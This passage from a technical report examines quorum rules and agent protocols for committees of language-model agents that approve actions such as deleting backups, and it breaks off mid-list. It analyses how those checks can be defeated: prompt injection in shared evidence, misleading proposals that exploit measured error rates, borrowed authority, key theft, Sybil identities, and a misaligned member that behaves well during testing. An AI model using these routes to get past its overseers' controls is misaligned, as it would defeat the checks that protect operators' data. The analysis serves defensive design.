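Heath LeBlanc and colleagues published a rule for this in 2013 called Weighted Mean-Subsequence-Reduced (W-MSR). Let F now be the largest number of Byzantine neighbours that any honest agent may have. In each round, an agent discards the F highest values above its own and the F lowest values below its own. If a side has fewer than F values, the agent discards all the values on that side. It then replaces its estimate with a weighted average of its own value and the remaining ones.

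For example, let F be 1, and suppose an agent that estimates 40 days receives estimates of 10, 35, 45, 60 and 100 from its neighbours. It discards 10 and 100. With equal weights, its new estimate is the average of its own 40 and the remaining 35, 45 and 60, which is 45. If a Byzantine neighbour reports a value above or below every honest estimate, the agent always discards it. The honest agents' estimates therefore stay between the lowest and highest honest starting values.

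The agents will reach a common value only if the network has enough links in the right places. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) defines this condition, which also comes from LeBlanc's work. A network is r-robust if, for any two separate groups of agents, at least one group contains an agent with r or more neighbours outside its group. For W-MSR, (2F + 1)-robustness is enough.

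To see why, take the honest agents with the highest values as one group and those with the lowest as the other. In one of these groups, some agent has at least 2F + 1 neighbours outside its group. At most F of them are Byzantine, so at least F + 1 are honest and have less extreme values. The agent discards at most F values on that side, so it keeps at least one of these honest values, which pulls its estimate towards the others.

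A network can have many links and still fail this test. Suppose there are two teams of five, and each agent can message everyone in its own team and one partner in the other. Cutting this network in two would require removing five agents. But if one team starts at 20 days and the other at 80, and F is 1, every agent receives one value from the other team and discards it as extreme. The teams never agree, even if no agent is Byzantine. By contrast, five agents that can all message one another form a 3-robust network, which is enough for F = 1.

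Lee and colleagues point out that when the agents are language models, each extra link adds to the cost of every round. Written answers also have no highest or lowest value, so their protocol, which adapts this approach, has each agent score the answers it receives.

W-MSR limits the influence of unusual values on a group, whether those values are right or wrong. If nine agents misread a log and estimate between 60 and 80 days, while one agent correctly estimates 10 days, the nine may discard the only correct value.

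### Assumptions that language-model agents break

The theory allows Byzantine members to do anything, but it makes strong assumptions about honest ones. In the proof by Pease and colleagues, an honest processor always passes on exactly what it received. An agent that summarises another agent's vote in its own words may change the vote. Honest members also sign only one vote on each proposal, whereas a language model rerun after a timeout may approve the first time and reject the second.

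Members must also be able to recognise when they are voting for the same thing. He and Yu give the example of two access policies that grant the same permission but list their fields in a different order. A protocol that compares the raw text treats them as different proposals and splits the votes between them.

Ordinary software can fix most of these problems by passing on the original signed messages, refusing to sign a second vote and converting proposals to a standard format. But the conversion can introduce a new problem. According to He and Yu, two validators may read the same wildcard in a policy differently, with only one taking it to include subfolders. They would then approve the same text while disagreeing about what it permits.

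Justifying a value for f is much harder. The theory lets Byzantine members work together, so shared faults do not invalidate the proofs as long as no more than f members are ever Byzantine. Hidden instructions in shared evidence could make all five members of a panel Byzantine at once. Many of the proofs also assume that the same members are Byzantine throughout, but an agent may follow hidden instructions in one proposal and behave normally on the next.

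When several computers keep copies of a database, each honest computer applies the same commands in the same way, so their databases match once they agree on the order of the commands. The most important difference with AI agents is that an honest agent can receive the right proposal and the right evidence and still misread the word "active".

### The Honest Quorum Problem

*The Honest Quorum Problem*, a July 2026 preprint by He and Yu, studies this situation. The problem occurs when enough members to form a quorum follow every rule of the protocol but approve an invalid proposal, meaning one that breaks a requirement of the application, such as keeping at least one restore point.

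One solution is to treat mistaken members as Byzantine. Lee and colleagues do this when they define Byzantine agents to include those that follow the protocol but give wrong answers. It is safe but wasteful. A group that expects one Byzantine member and up to three mistaken ones would need 3 × 4 + 1 = 13 members. He and Yu point out that a mistaken member signs only one vote, so it cannot help to approve two conflicting proposals. They use three separate limits instead:

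- f is the largest number of Byzantine members.
- e is the largest number of honest members that endorse the same invalid proposal.
- u is the largest number of honest members whose support is unusable when a proposal is valid. They may reject it, abstain, run out of time or give an answer that the protocol cannot match with the others.

A member can count towards both e and u, because e concerns invalid proposals and u concerns valid ones. The limit f is a worst-case assumption, whereas the limits e and u hold only with a stated probability, such as 95%, and only for a particular committee and type of proposal.

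Three conditions on the quorum follow from these limits. An invalid proposal can collect at most f Byzantine votes and e mistaken ones, so it fails if

q > f + e

The group also has to avoid approving two conflicting proposals. As before, two quorums must share more than f members, so 2q − N > f, which is the same as

q > (N + f)/2

Neither e nor u appears here, because honest members do not sign conflicting votes, even when they are wrong.

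Finally, a valid proposal must be able to pass. The f Byzantine members may refuse to vote and u honest members may give no usable support, which leaves N − f − u votes. The quorum cannot be larger than that:

q ≤ N − f − u

If e and u each hold with 95% probability, all three conditions work as intended with at least 90% probability, because the two probabilities of failure add up to at most 10%.

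### Choosing a quorum for ten members

In a committee with N = 10, f = 1, e = 3 and u = 2, the quorum must exceed 4 to block invalid proposals and 5.5 to prevent conflicting approvals. It can be at most 7 if valid proposals are to pass, so the quorum must be 6 or 7. The table shows what happens when e or u changes.

| e | u | Smallest safe quorum | Largest quorum that valid proposals can reach | Quorums that work |
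|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 6 | 7 | 6 or 7 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 | 4 | 6 | 5 | none |
| 5 | 2 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 6 | 2 | 8 | 7 | none |

When u is 4, only five members can be relied on to approve a valid proposal, but a quorum needs six to prevent conflicting approvals, so no quorum size works. The committee fails because too many members might not approve valid proposals, even though the number who endorse invalid ones has not increased.

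The choice between 6 and 7 depends on which error is worse. A quorum of 6 still works if e turns out to be 4 or u to be 3. A quorum of 7 still works if e turns out to be 5, but not if u is higher than 2. For deleting backups, 7 seems the better choice, because a wrong deletion does far more harm than an unnecessary delay.

The result for u = 4 also depends on how the group counts votes. If one trusted service counts them all and refuses to approve conflicting proposals, quorums do not need to overlap. A quorum of 5 would then satisfy the other two conditions. This matters because the admission procedure in *The Honest Quorum Problem* has a service that collects and counts the votes.

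Adding members can also help. With twelve members and the same values of f, e and u, a quorum of 7 works again. But e and u would probably change, particularly if the new members were copies of existing ones and tended to fail with them.

He and Yu illustrate the effect of diversity with two imaginary committees of seven, each with f = 1. One consists of copies of a single model, with e = 5 and u = 2. Blocking invalid proposals would require a quorum of seven, but a valid proposal is guaranteed only four votes. The other uses three families of models, with e = 2 and u = 1, and a quorum of exactly 5 works. They chose these numbers to show the calculation, so the example is not evidence that mixing models lowers e at all.

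The conditions also work with weights instead of member counts. The database panel must allow for a Byzantine specialist with a weight of 3, which leaves a combined weight of 7 for the other members. Approval needs 7, so the panel is guaranteed to approve a valid change only if u is zero. It blocks invalid changes as long as the honest members that wrongly endorse them have a combined weight of at most 3.

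### Why vote counts cannot guarantee a correct decision

The three conditions assume a limit on e. He and Yu prove that without such a limit, or some other outside check, no rule that uses only votes, signatures and voters' identities can guarantee a correct decision.

The proof compares a situation where the folder `/backups/active/` holds spare copies, so deleting it is harmless, with one where it holds the only copies. Suppose the same members cast the same signed votes on the same proposal in both situations, with the same evidence attached. A rule that only counts votes must then give the same result in both, even if the votes are weighted, because the weighted totals are also the same. If the rule approves the deletion, it is wrong in the second situation. A rule that never approves anything avoids this error, but nobody would use it.

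The proof is short because it allows honest members to make any errors, including all being wrong together every time. It therefore doesn't show how often a real committee is wrong. The assumptions of Condorcet's theorem limit how often many members endorse the same invalid proposal, so its seemingly opposite conclusion is compatible with the proof. He and Yu say such a limit is one of the things that can fill the gap. A committee with a good record can still provide strong evidence that a proposal is valid.

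The other ways to fill the gap are a trusted checker, independent evidence or a fixed test, such as a script that confirms that a restore point remains. Giving the members better evidence to read would probably lower e, but they could all misread it, so a guarantee requires something other than the vote to check the evidence.

The theorem is not an argument for replacing the committee with a single expert, since a single signature has the same weakness.

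### Measuring e and u

An operator needs values for e and u to use the three conditions. He and Yu suggest giving a committee many proposals whose validity is already known. The operator then counts how many honest members endorse each invalid proposal and how many give no usable support to each valid one. The preprint describes how to run such a study but reports no measurements of e or u for a real committee.

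The operator has to examine the votes on each proposal together, because individual error rates and correlations between pairs don't determine how often all the members of a quorum are wrong at once. Suppose three members are each wrong half the time and every pair of them is independent. Depending on how the errors fall, all three may be wrong together a quarter of the time, which would make a quorum of three dangerous, or never, which would make it safe.

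Showing that an error is rare requires many test cases. If 500 independent tests produce no case in which more than e members endorse the same invalid proposal, the operator can conclude with 95% confidence only that this happens in less than about 0.6% of cases. To show at the same confidence level that it happens less than once in a million cases, the operator would need about three million failure-free tests with known answers.

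The preprint also calculates e differently from how it formally defines it. For a class of proposals, the definition requires a limit that holds for every proposal in the class at once. The worked example instead uses a limit that the errors exceed in no more than 5% of sampled proposals. This supports a claim about average performance but does not limit the errors in the remaining 5%. He and Yu say that the two kinds of guarantee are not interchangeable.

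An attacker can exploit the difference between randomly sampled proposals and proposals chosen to cause errors. Suppose the committee of ten uses a quorum of 7, and 99% of invalid proposals get endorsements from at most three honest members. The other 1% have misleading folder names, and eight of the nine honest members endorse them. A random sample would support a bound of e = 3 mistaken honest members at the 95% level. An attacker who discovers the weakness can submit only proposals with misleading names. Each gets at least eight votes and passes without a Byzantine member's vote. The rate of wrong approvals among invalid proposals rises from about 1% to 100%, even though the measurement was accurate for the sample.

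The safe response is to use the highest e across everything an attacker could submit, which is 8 in this example. The quorum would then have to be 10, but valid proposals are guaranteed only 7 votes, so the committee could not decide such cases automatically. He and Yu also suggest increasing f to include members that an attacker can influence, but no quorum works with f = 9.

Measurements also go out of date, so He and Yu suggest that each one should typically expire after 30 days, or immediately if a model, its information sources or its tools change. Model providers sometimes update their systems without notice, so operators would have to keep running test cases to detect changes. Until a new measurement is ready, the system would use a stricter quorum or send decisions to a human.

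Before each vote, the system should also check that the proposal belongs to the class on which the committee was tested. Software can do this reliably for a change to a particular type of setting, but it is much less likely to recognise that a folder name is misleading. A misaligned member is a further difficulty because, if it votes sensibly during testing, it lowers the measured e and the operator has no reason to include it in f.

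## Protocol specifications: negotiating capabilities

The calculations in the last two sections start from a fixed list of members. Before any vote, someone has to establish which agents belong on that list, what each can do and who gave it permission. Several published protocols deal with parts of this. Most were designed for one agent hiring or calling another, so they need some adapting before they can be used to fill a committee.

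### The Contract Net Protocol

R. G. Smith introduced the Contract Net Protocol in 1980. An agent with a task, called the manager, announces it to other agents. Agents that could do the work send bids, and the manager awards the task to one of them. For example, a database agent might request a check of a change to its backup settings. One bidder might offer an answer within a minute and another better knowledge of the storage system.

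In Contract Net, the manager has little information except the bids. Huang, Sheriff and colleagues (2025), in *Agent Capability Negotiation and Binding Protocol (ACNBP)*, object that the protocol has no proper way to verify those bids, and that a later standardised version still relied on what agents reported about themselves. The lack of verification matters less when one company writes all the agents.

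### Ten steps from search to contract

Huang and colleagues designed ACNBP for agents that may never have dealt with each other. It depends on the Agent Name Service, a directory similar to the internet's system for looking up website addresses, except that agents can search it by capability. Each listing describes a capability, its input and output, its limits and its security requirements, without revealing how the agent does the work.

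In one example, a legal agent needs a confidential contract translated from English into French within 24 hours. In step 1, it searches the directory and finds four translation agents. In step 2, it screens them in five phases, checking whether their capabilities match the task, whether their security certificates are valid, and then their past performance, cost and risks. It ranks a government-certified translator first.

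In steps 3 to 5, the legal agent exchanges signed requests and offers with the top three candidates and sets up encrypted connections. It then checks that the message formats match, that both sides mean the same thing by the task, and that each candidate has the resources, security and time to do it. In step 6, it accepts the government-certified translator and rejects the others. The translator signs a binding commitment in step 7 and does the work in step 8. The legal agent accepts or rejects the result in step 9, and step 10 updates the records, including the translator's reputation.

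The hardest of these checks is confirming that both sides mean the same thing, and Huang and colleagues give no procedure for it. A validator that offers to "assess changes to backups" might check only that a command is well formed, while the requester assumes it will also check whether the folder holds the last copies.

Filling committee seats this way also creates a conflict of interest, because the agent that needs the service chooses who provides it. A database agent that chose its own validators could pick lenient ones, and might do so unintentionally if it gave better ratings to validators that had approved its earlier proposals. The operator or a separate service should therefore make the selection.

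The threat analysis in ACNBP uses the MAESTRO framework, which divides an agent system into seven layers, from the language model up to the whole population of agents. The defences against message tampering are fairly specific. Signatures reveal altered messages, and one-time numbers and timestamps reveal resent ones. Rate limits and compulsory computing work make it harder to flood the system with requests. The defences against a compromised agent are much vaguer. The system should watch for unusual behaviour and isolate the agent, but Huang and colleagues do not define what counts as unusual.

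They also propose zero-knowledge proofs, which let an agent prove a statement without revealing the information behind it. Such a proof could show that a private program got a certain score on a fixed test, but not that a validator will judge the next proposal well, because nobody has a formula for that.

Huang and colleagues report no measurements. They say they demonstrate the protocol's effectiveness, but their evidence is the threat analysis and the invented translation example. They leave performance tests and formal verification to future work.

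### Agent Trust Negotiation

*Agent Trust Negotiation* (Somoza, 2026) addresses the narrower problem of how two agents settle what they may do together after they have found each other and confirmed their identities. Each agent presents three signed documents.

The capability manifest lists what the agent is willing to do. For each capability, it gives the permitted actions and resources, limits on time and cost, whether the agent may change data, and whether it may contact outside systems or other agents. It also lists refusals, such as "no financial transactions". Each capability includes a link to its definition and a digital fingerprint of the definition. If two agents use the same name for different definitions, the protocol treats them as different capabilities. Agents that agree on a capability therefore refer to the same text, though they may still interpret it differently.

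The delegation chain shows who authorised the agent. A company might authorise its operations department, which then authorises the agent. Each link has a signature and an expiry date, and no link may grant more than the one above it. Somoza's sample chain breaks this last rule if read literally. An organisation permits a department to deploy agents and delegate to them, and the department then permits an agent to read data and run tasks. Permission to delegate presumably includes permission to grant these abilities, but Somoza gives no rule that says so.

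The provenance attestation describes the agent's software, language model and runtime environment, and can include fingerprints of the model and its standing instructions. A committee could use these fingerprints to detect when a member's model has changed, which is when He and Yu want that member's error measurements to expire. It could also use them to detect members that are copies of each other. But every part of the attestation is optional, and it proves only what the operator had deployed when the attestation was made.

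The agents then exchange four messages. The first agent sends its documents and a request, and the second replies with its own documents and an offer. The first accepts or makes a counteroffer, and the protocol allows two counteroffers. The second then issues a receipt that records the agreement, and both sign it. Somoza allows 30 seconds for the whole exchange and estimates that a first meeting would take 0.5 to 1.5 seconds.

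### Intersecting two sets of permissions

The offer contains only what both agents allow. Suppose an outside auditor's agent can vote on a change to a company's backups and wants to inspect the backups first. The company's storage agent controls access to them. The table applies Somoza's rules to invented requests and offers.

| Term | Auditor's agent | Storage agent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | read, list, delete | read, list | read, list |
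| Folders | `/backups/*` | `/backups/active/*` | `/backups/active/*` |
| Requests per minute | 600 | 200 | 200 |
| Hours (UTC) | 08:00–18:00 | 12:00–22:00 | 12:00–18:00 |
| Effects | may change data | read only | read only |
| Maximum cost | $0.30 | $0.50 | $0.30 |
| Preconditions | encrypted connection | human approval | both |

The result keeps the list entries that both sides include, the lower value for each numerical limit, and the stricter option for settings such as effects. Preconditions from both sides apply, so the auditor's agent needs both an encrypted connection and a human's approval. The agents would have no agreement on this capability if the actions, folders or hours had nothing in common, if their definitions differed, or if either agent's refusals covered it.

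Under these rules, an agent never gets more than the other side offers. But an agent that asks for everything gets the whole offer, so the protection depends on the storage agent keeping its offer narrow enough.

Somoza defines the agreed scope as including what each agent has authority to do, but the step-by-step rules compare only the manifests. In the sample documents, the manifest lists summarising, translating and classifying, but the delegation chain authorises only the first two. A developer would have to add a step that removes classification.

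Somoza built a prototype in which two artificial agents with different limits reached exactly the agreement the rules require. This is good evidence that software can do the calculation, but the prototype is unaudited and not ready for production.

An agent can break even a correct agreement. Somoza acknowledges this and describes the protocol as a way to produce evidence. If an agent promises not to delete anything and then deletes the backups, the company has signed proof of the broken promise but has still lost the backups. For high-stakes uses, Somoza therefore requires separate enforcement, such as a gateway that checks every outgoing command against the agreement.

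### The draft's status

Agent Trust Negotiation is an individual internet draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. It is not a standard, and the IETF has not endorsed it. In July 2026, the IETF's *Dynamic Multi-agent Secured Collaboration (dmsc)* page still listed the May version, which expires on 30 November 2026 unless Somoza renews it. Somoza refers to a DMSC working group, but slides from the IETF's 126th meeting describe DMSC as an exploratory session that was not meant to form one.

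Schwartz (2026), commenting on an earlier version of the proposal on an IETF mailing list, found its separate chain of signatures much more complicated than ordinary web server authentication and saw no clear benefit. Somoza then made web addresses the default way to identify agents but kept the signatures, because an auditor may need to verify a document long after the original connection has closed. This argument is reasonable when two companies might later dispute a decision, but weaker when one company owns all the agents. Another draft submitted to the IETF (2026) applies existing standards for authentication and authorisation to agents instead of defining a new protocol.

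### What five common protocols define

Two agents that have agreed on permissions still need a shared way to vote. Kang and Diponegoro compared five protocols, as they stood in June 2026, with six requirements for collective decisions:

- membership, including admission, removal and roles
- deliberation, meaning structured challenges and responses
- voting, with a quorum and rounds
- preservation of dissent in the final record
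- escalation to a human under defined conditions
- an audit record that reveals tampering and lets someone reconstruct the decision

They found no protocol that fully met any of these requirements. Voting, preservation of dissent and escalation were missing from all five.

| Protocol | Main purpose | Requirements partly met |
|---|---|---|
| Model Context Protocol (MCP) | giving agents access to tools and data | audit |
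| Agent2Agent (A2A) | finding other agents and handing them tasks | membership |
| Agent Communication Protocol (ACP) | structured messages and negotiation | membership, deliberation |
| Agent Network Protocol (ANP) | routing messages between agents | none |
| ERC-8004 | identity and reputation records on the Ethereum blockchain | membership, audit |

Kang and Diponegoro distinguish between what a protocol can carry and what it defines. A2A can already carry a message containing the words "I approve", but it does not define that message as a vote. A2A software therefore has no standard way to check that the sender is a member, reject a second vote or calculate whether the group has a quorum. Each developer has to write these rules. If one company's software counts abstentions towards the quorum and another's does not, their agents can receive identical messages and disagree about the result.

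Some of the classifications are debatable. MCP lets a server ask a person for input while a tool is running, but Kang and Diponegoro count escalation as absent because MCP does not define when a group's decision must go to a human. Another reader might count the input feature as partial support. The finding on voting depends much less on such judgements.

Vote weights do not appear in the six requirements either. Kang and Diponegoro's sample vote message includes the voter, the round and a position on a numerical scale, but no weight. Even a protocol that met all six requirements might therefore leave weighted voting to each developer.

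Developers could add the missing features as extensions to A2A, which explicitly allows new message types and procedures. Kang and Diponegoro found that nobody had proposed an extension for group decisions, but estimated that extensions could narrow the gap considerably within six to twelve months. They consider MCP a worse fit because it connects agents to tools, and each member of a group would have to act as both client and server.

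### False claims about capability

An agent can get onto a committee, or get a larger vote weight, by claiming an ability it lacks. The false claim can be an honest mistake, since a language model can misjudge what it is good at.

Suppose five independent agents are each right 60% of the time. With equal votes, the group is right 68.3% of the time. If one agent claims to be right 90% of the time and the operator believes it, the log-odds formula gives it enough weight to decide every vote, and the group's accuracy falls to 60%.

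A signature on a claim proves who made it, but not that it is true. Microsoft's *AgentMesh Trust and Coordination* (2025), a draft specification for networks of agents, therefore ignores what an agent reports about its own trustworthiness. When two agents meet, the software looks up the other agent's capabilities and trust score in a central registry. This prevents an agent from raising its own score simply by reporting a higher one, but the registry's entries are only as reliable as whoever supplies them. Other agents can also submit endorsements, but Microsoft warns that these are unsigned and that a malicious endorser can invent them.

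Huang and colleagues suggest monitored test scenarios, which check the claim more directly. Even a short test can expose a large exaggeration. If passing requires at least 16 correct answers on 20 questions with known answers, an agent that is right 90% of the time has about a 96% chance of passing, and one that is right 60% of the time has about a 5% chance. This assumes that the questions resemble the real decisions and that the agent behaves the same way outside the test.

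Huang and colleagues, Somoza and Microsoft describe these defences but report no measurements of how well any of their designs withstand false claims, borrowed authority or multiple identities.

### Borrowed authority

An agent borrows authority when it acts with permissions that belong to someone else. Suppose the database agent isn't allowed to delete backups, so it asks a maintenance agent that is. If the maintenance agent checks only its own permissions, it deletes the backup folder without a committee vote.

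Under Microsoft's specification, if agent A trusts B and B trusts C, A must still verify C for itself. Somoza's manifest can either require a new negotiation whenever one agent calls another or let the called agent inherit the existing agreement. In the backup example, the maintenance agent should check who originally asked for the deletion and whether the committee approved it.

The two designs also differ in how one agent gives permissions to another. Somoza's delegation chain does not let anyone pass on more authority than they have. Microsoft's listed steps for issuing a permission do not include checking that the issuer has it. One of Microsoft's examples is also too permissive, because an agent with permission to run a calculator passes a check for permission to run tools in general. Microsoft attributes this result to a matching rule, but that rule lets general permissions cover specific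 ones, not the reverse.

Key theft is harder to deal with. An attacker who steals the database specialist's signing key can cast the specialist's vote, which has a weight of 3, with a genuine signature. Microsoft's software can cancel in a single operation everything a compromised agent has granted, but someone has to notice the theft first. In Somoza's protocol, checking for cancelled permissions is optional. An agent that skips the check could accept a cancelled permission until it expires, and the agent's permission in the sample chain lasts three months.

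### One party with many identities

In a Sybil attack, one party enters many agents under different names to gain votes. If new members can join the database panel with a weight of 1 each, and approval still takes a total weight of 7, seven new agents can approve any proposal by themselves.

Raising the quorum as the group grows helps only partly. If approval takes 70% of the total weight, an attacker needs 24 new members to outvote the original panel, whose combined weight is 10. But five can block every approval, because the original members then have only two-thirds of the weight. This is the one-third limit from quorum theory.

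Signatures do not stop an attacker from entering many agents, since the attacker can create a separate key for each one. Tests of ability do little to stop this either. If an agent that is right 60% of the time has a 5% chance of passing the 20-question test, an attacker who enters 20 such agents can expect one to pass, provided their errors are independent.

The threat analysis by Huang and colleagues does not cover this attack. Their per-agent request limits were not designed to stop it, and an attacker can get around them by using more agents. Microsoft adds an overall limit, but that creates a different vulnerability. By default, each agent may make 10 requests per second and the whole network 100, so ten identities can use up the network's allowance and delay everyone else's votes.

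Microsoft makes new identities less useful. Agents must be in the registry, where they start with a trust score of 500 out of 1,000, below the default threshold of 700 for full communication. An attacker would have to run each agent well enough to raise its score, which takes effort but is possible with patience. Kang and Diponegoro's sample admission message lists the agent that invited the newcomer and two others that endorse the newcomer. This leaves a useful record, although an attacker's existing agents could endorse its new ones.

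The most promising defence is probably to assign weight to the party accountable for the agents. Somoza's delegation chains could support this, because the chains of all agents that a company authorises lead back to that company. If the company has a total weight of 1, it gains nothing by splitting that weight among 24 agents. The designer would have to add this rule, since Somoza's protocol does not cover voting. Someone would also have to check that two companies are not fronts for the same owner. For a closed group such as the database panel, the operator can avoid most of the problem by approving each member individually.

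## Protocol specifications: policy limits on proposals and approval

Even a carefully chosen group needs limits on what its members can do together. A policy can block a proposal before anyone votes, restrict how members negotiate, and set the conditions under which their votes are enough to act. In the database example, a ban on changes outside maintenance hours blocks proposals, a cap of five rounds of discussion would restrict negotiation, and the required weight of 7 determines when the votes are enough.

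### Limits on what may be proposed

The members can supply some of these limits themselves. In the Alternating Offers Protocol, a common design for two agents, an agent can only make an offer, accept the last one or walk away. An agent whose offer fails does not learn why. *Increasing negotiation performance at the edge of the network* (Vente, Kimmig and colleagues, 2020) lets each agent attach a constraint to its counter-offer. The constraint rules out one value for one issue.

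In one example, two drones divide up an area to patrol for wildfires. Both want sector Sierra, and one lacks the power to climb to sector Tango. If it attaches this constraint to its counter-offer, the other drone stops offering it Tango. The other drone can then take Tango itself or, if it can't, end the negotiation quickly. A negotiation over five issues with five values each has 3,125 possible agreements, and ruling out one value removes 625 of them. If the two agents' constraints together rule out every value for one issue, the agents know at once that they cannot agree.

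Vente and colleagues simulated 261,225 negotiating problems with and without constraints. The constraints reduced the number of messages by 75 on average but by a median of only 8, so a minority of very long negotiations accounts for most of the reduction. Among agents that started with their favourite offer and gradually conceded, the outcome with constraints was equally good in 82% of cases, better in 15% and worse in 3%. The reduction would probably be smaller in practice, because the simulation placed constraints on the options the other agent liked best, where ruling them out helps most. The simulated agents also followed simple scripts and reported their constraints truthfully, whereas a self-interested agent could claim that an option is impossible when it merely dislikes it.

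An owner can instead impose limits that do not depend on the agent's honesty. *AESP* (Wang, 2026) describes such a policy for agents that spend cryptocurrency. Before each payment, software runs eight checks in a fixed order. The table shows the limits in Wang's sample policy, with all amounts in the same currency.

| What the software checks | Limit in the sample policy |
|---|---|
| Size of the payment | at most 100 |
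| Time of day | 09:00 to 21:00 |
| Recipient | one of 10 listed addresses |
| Blockchain | one of 3 |
| Type of transaction | one of 4 |
| First payment | a human must review it |
| Balance afterwards | at least 10 |
| Total spending | at most 500 a day, 2,000 a week and 5,000 a month |

If the payment passes every check, the software signs it. Otherwise the request goes to the owner, who by default has 30 minutes to answer. Loosening the policy also requires the owner's approval. Adding a recipient requires an ordinary confirmation, while raising a spending limit requires a fingerprint or face scan.

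Wang's design also closes some loopholes. The software reads the amount and recipient from the payment itself, not from the agent's description of it. It reserves the money when it checks the budget, so an agent cannot get ten simultaneous requests approved against the same remaining funds. A sub-agent's spending counts against the budget of the agent above it, so creating sub-agents doesn't give an agent more to spend. Wang acknowledges that the policy enforces nothing if the agent has another way to reach the signing key.

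Wang has not yet reported results, but plans to run 1,500 artificial requests, 1,000 of them unauthorised, and aims to block at least 90% of the unauthorised ones automatically. About 950 of the unauthorised requests break a written condition, so the policy could reach the target while missing all of the roughly 50 that break none. It is also unclear what would count as blocked, because the published procedure sends every failed request to a human rather than rejecting it.

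The *Agent Governance Protocol* from BIAN, a banking industry standards body, allows four verdicts on an action: approve it automatically, require a human's signature, escalate it or deny it. In the short sample program on BIAN's promotional page, the finance agent's own code issues the permission to pay an invoice and supplies the verdict "allow". An agent could therefore approve its own payments unless the server recomputes the verdict. The page gives no evaluation results.

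### Rules for the negotiation

Even when every offer complies with the policy, an agent might reply out of turn, move the deadline or keep changing its mind. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, preprint, August 2026) presents rules against this that software can check on A2A messages. In its bargaining protocol, every offer must state its turn number, the proposed division and the deadline. Turn numbers must go up by one, and nobody may change the deadline once the negotiation has begun. An agent also may not propose a worse division for itself two turns in a row without giving a reason.

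A program between the two agents checks each message before delivering it. If a message breaks a firm rule, the program returns it to the sender. If a message follows the rules but looks like a mistake, such as an unexplained concession, the program delivers it with a note attached.

Albayaydh and Zhao tested these rules on two agents that had to divide 100 units of item A and 100 units of item B. One agent valued A at 2 points per unit and B at 1, and the other had the opposite values. The best deal gives each agent all of the item it values more, for a combined 400 points. Splitting both items evenly produces 300 points, or 75% of the best total.

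The researchers ran 30 negotiations for each model in each of three conditions. The averages below cover only the negotiations that ended in agreement. The standard deviation measures how far results typically lie from their average.

| Model | Condition | Reached agreement | Average share of best total | Standard deviation (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | free conversation | 90% | 75.3% | 10.2 |
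| Llama 3.1 8B | rules, unchecked | 100% | 75.8% | 15.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | rules, checked | 100% | 78.2% | 8.3 |
| Llama 4 Scout | free conversation | 93.3% | 76.1% | 9.3 |
| Llama 4 Scout | rules, unchecked | 100% | 83.5% | 6.6 |
| Llama 4 Scout | rules, checked | 100% | 82.8% | 5.8 |

The rules improved the agreement rate less than the table suggests. Albayaydh and Zhao read the smaller model's three failed conversations and found that two had ended in agreements their software had missed, so the true rate was about 97%.

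Checking the messages made the smaller model's results much more consistent, but the change for Llama 4 Scout was small enough to be chance. Checking hardly affected the averages, and the smaller model never did much better than an even split. Rules about turn numbers and deadlines can keep a negotiation orderly, but they do not help an agent notice a better trade.

In a second experiment, three agents bid for one item, and the highest bidder won and paid the second-highest bid. An agent's best strategy is to bid what the item is worth to it, because its bid affects whether it wins but not the price it pays. With each model, the agent that valued the item most won all 30 auctions. With Llama 4 Scout, that agent always bid its true value of 90. With Llama 3.1 8B, it bid 90 only once, and its bids ranged from 75 to 100. These errors probably did no harm, because the next agent valued the item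 at only 65. But a company that looked only at who won would not notice the difference between the models. Albayaydh and Zhao warn that replacing the model behind an agent could also change its bargaining behaviour without anyone noticing.

In the experiment closest to a group decision, three agents had to divide five jobs and all accept exactly the same division within six rounds. They succeeded in 1 of 24 attempts, and the researchers used up their computing allowance before running the other two conditions. The researchers suggest requiring a majority instead of unanimity in future tests. The results therefore support checking messages between two agents, but they don't show that it helps a larger group.

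### When a vote is enough

*MOPaC* (Murukannaiah and Jonker, 2022) describes a protocol for groups that can go ahead without everyone's consent. Each member has a power, which works like a vote weight, and a deal needs a minimum combined power. In each round, every member makes a proposal and then votes on all the proposals. A member that accepts a proposal also states the smallest and largest combined power with which it would go ahead.

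After seeing all the votes, the members vote again. A member may accept a proposal it rejected before, but it cannot withdraw an acceptance or lower the minimum it set. The protocol then looks for a group whose combined power lies within every member's limits. If several groups qualify, it chooses the most powerful one.

Suppose the database panel uses this protocol to decide how to free disk space, with its vote weights as powers and a minimum of 7. When each member backed only its favourite option, no option reached 7. This time the database, security and compliance members, with a combined power of 7, all accept moving the old backups. But the compliance member sets a minimum of 9 because it wants the dependencies member to agree as well, so the first vote produces no deal. The dependencies member sees that its consent would secure the deal and accepts in the second vote, which brings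 the combined power to 9.

The upper limit is useful when a deal can include only a limited number of members, as when friends look for flats to share. Murukannaiah and Jonker then let the remaining members make their own deals. This would be dangerous for a shared database unless the minimum power, like any quorum, is high enough to prevent two conflicting deals.

Murukannaiah and Jonker did not test the protocol. Their simplest method checks every possible group for every proposal. Ten members can form 1,013 groups of two or more, so the method is practical only for small panels.

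### A scheduler, critics and four conditions

SW4RM's *RFC* (2026) has controls at all three points. SW4RM is a small project, and version 0.5.0 of its specification dates from January 2026. Its numerical defaults are recommendations, and the specification reports no tests of them.

When a negotiation opens, a central program called the scheduler sets the policy. It starts from a standard policy and takes the members' preferences into account, but reduces any that exceed its limits. For example, if a member wants 20 rounds and the scheduler allows at most 8, the member gets 8. The scheduler then sends the final policy to all members.

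The policy limits the number of rounds, the time for each round and the amount of text models may process. It also limits how often proposals may swing back and forth. It can require a pause for a human between rounds or before final acceptance. Software should reject a malformed draft without using up a round. Fixed tests score each valid draft first, and the policy sets how much a language model's opinion can add to that score.

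SW4RM has a separate procedure for approving finished items, such as a plan, a piece of code or the settings for a deployment. Validators, which the specification calls critics, each give the item a score from 0 to 10, state their confidence from 0 to 1 and mark it as a pass or a fail. A coordinator, usually the scheduler, combines the votes. If s is a critic's score and c its confidence, the natural formula for the confidence-weighted mean is

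(c₁s₁ + c₂s₂ + … + cₙsₙ) / (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ)

Each critic's confidence therefore acts as its vote weight. The specification describes the weighted mean only in words. In its example, one critic gives a score of 8 with confidence 0.9 and another gives 6 with confidence 0.7. The example lists the mean as 7.2, but weighting the scores by confidence gives 7.13. Two developers could follow the specification and get different results in a close case.

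The coordinator should approve an item automatically if it meets four conditions:

- The weighted mean is at least 7.0.
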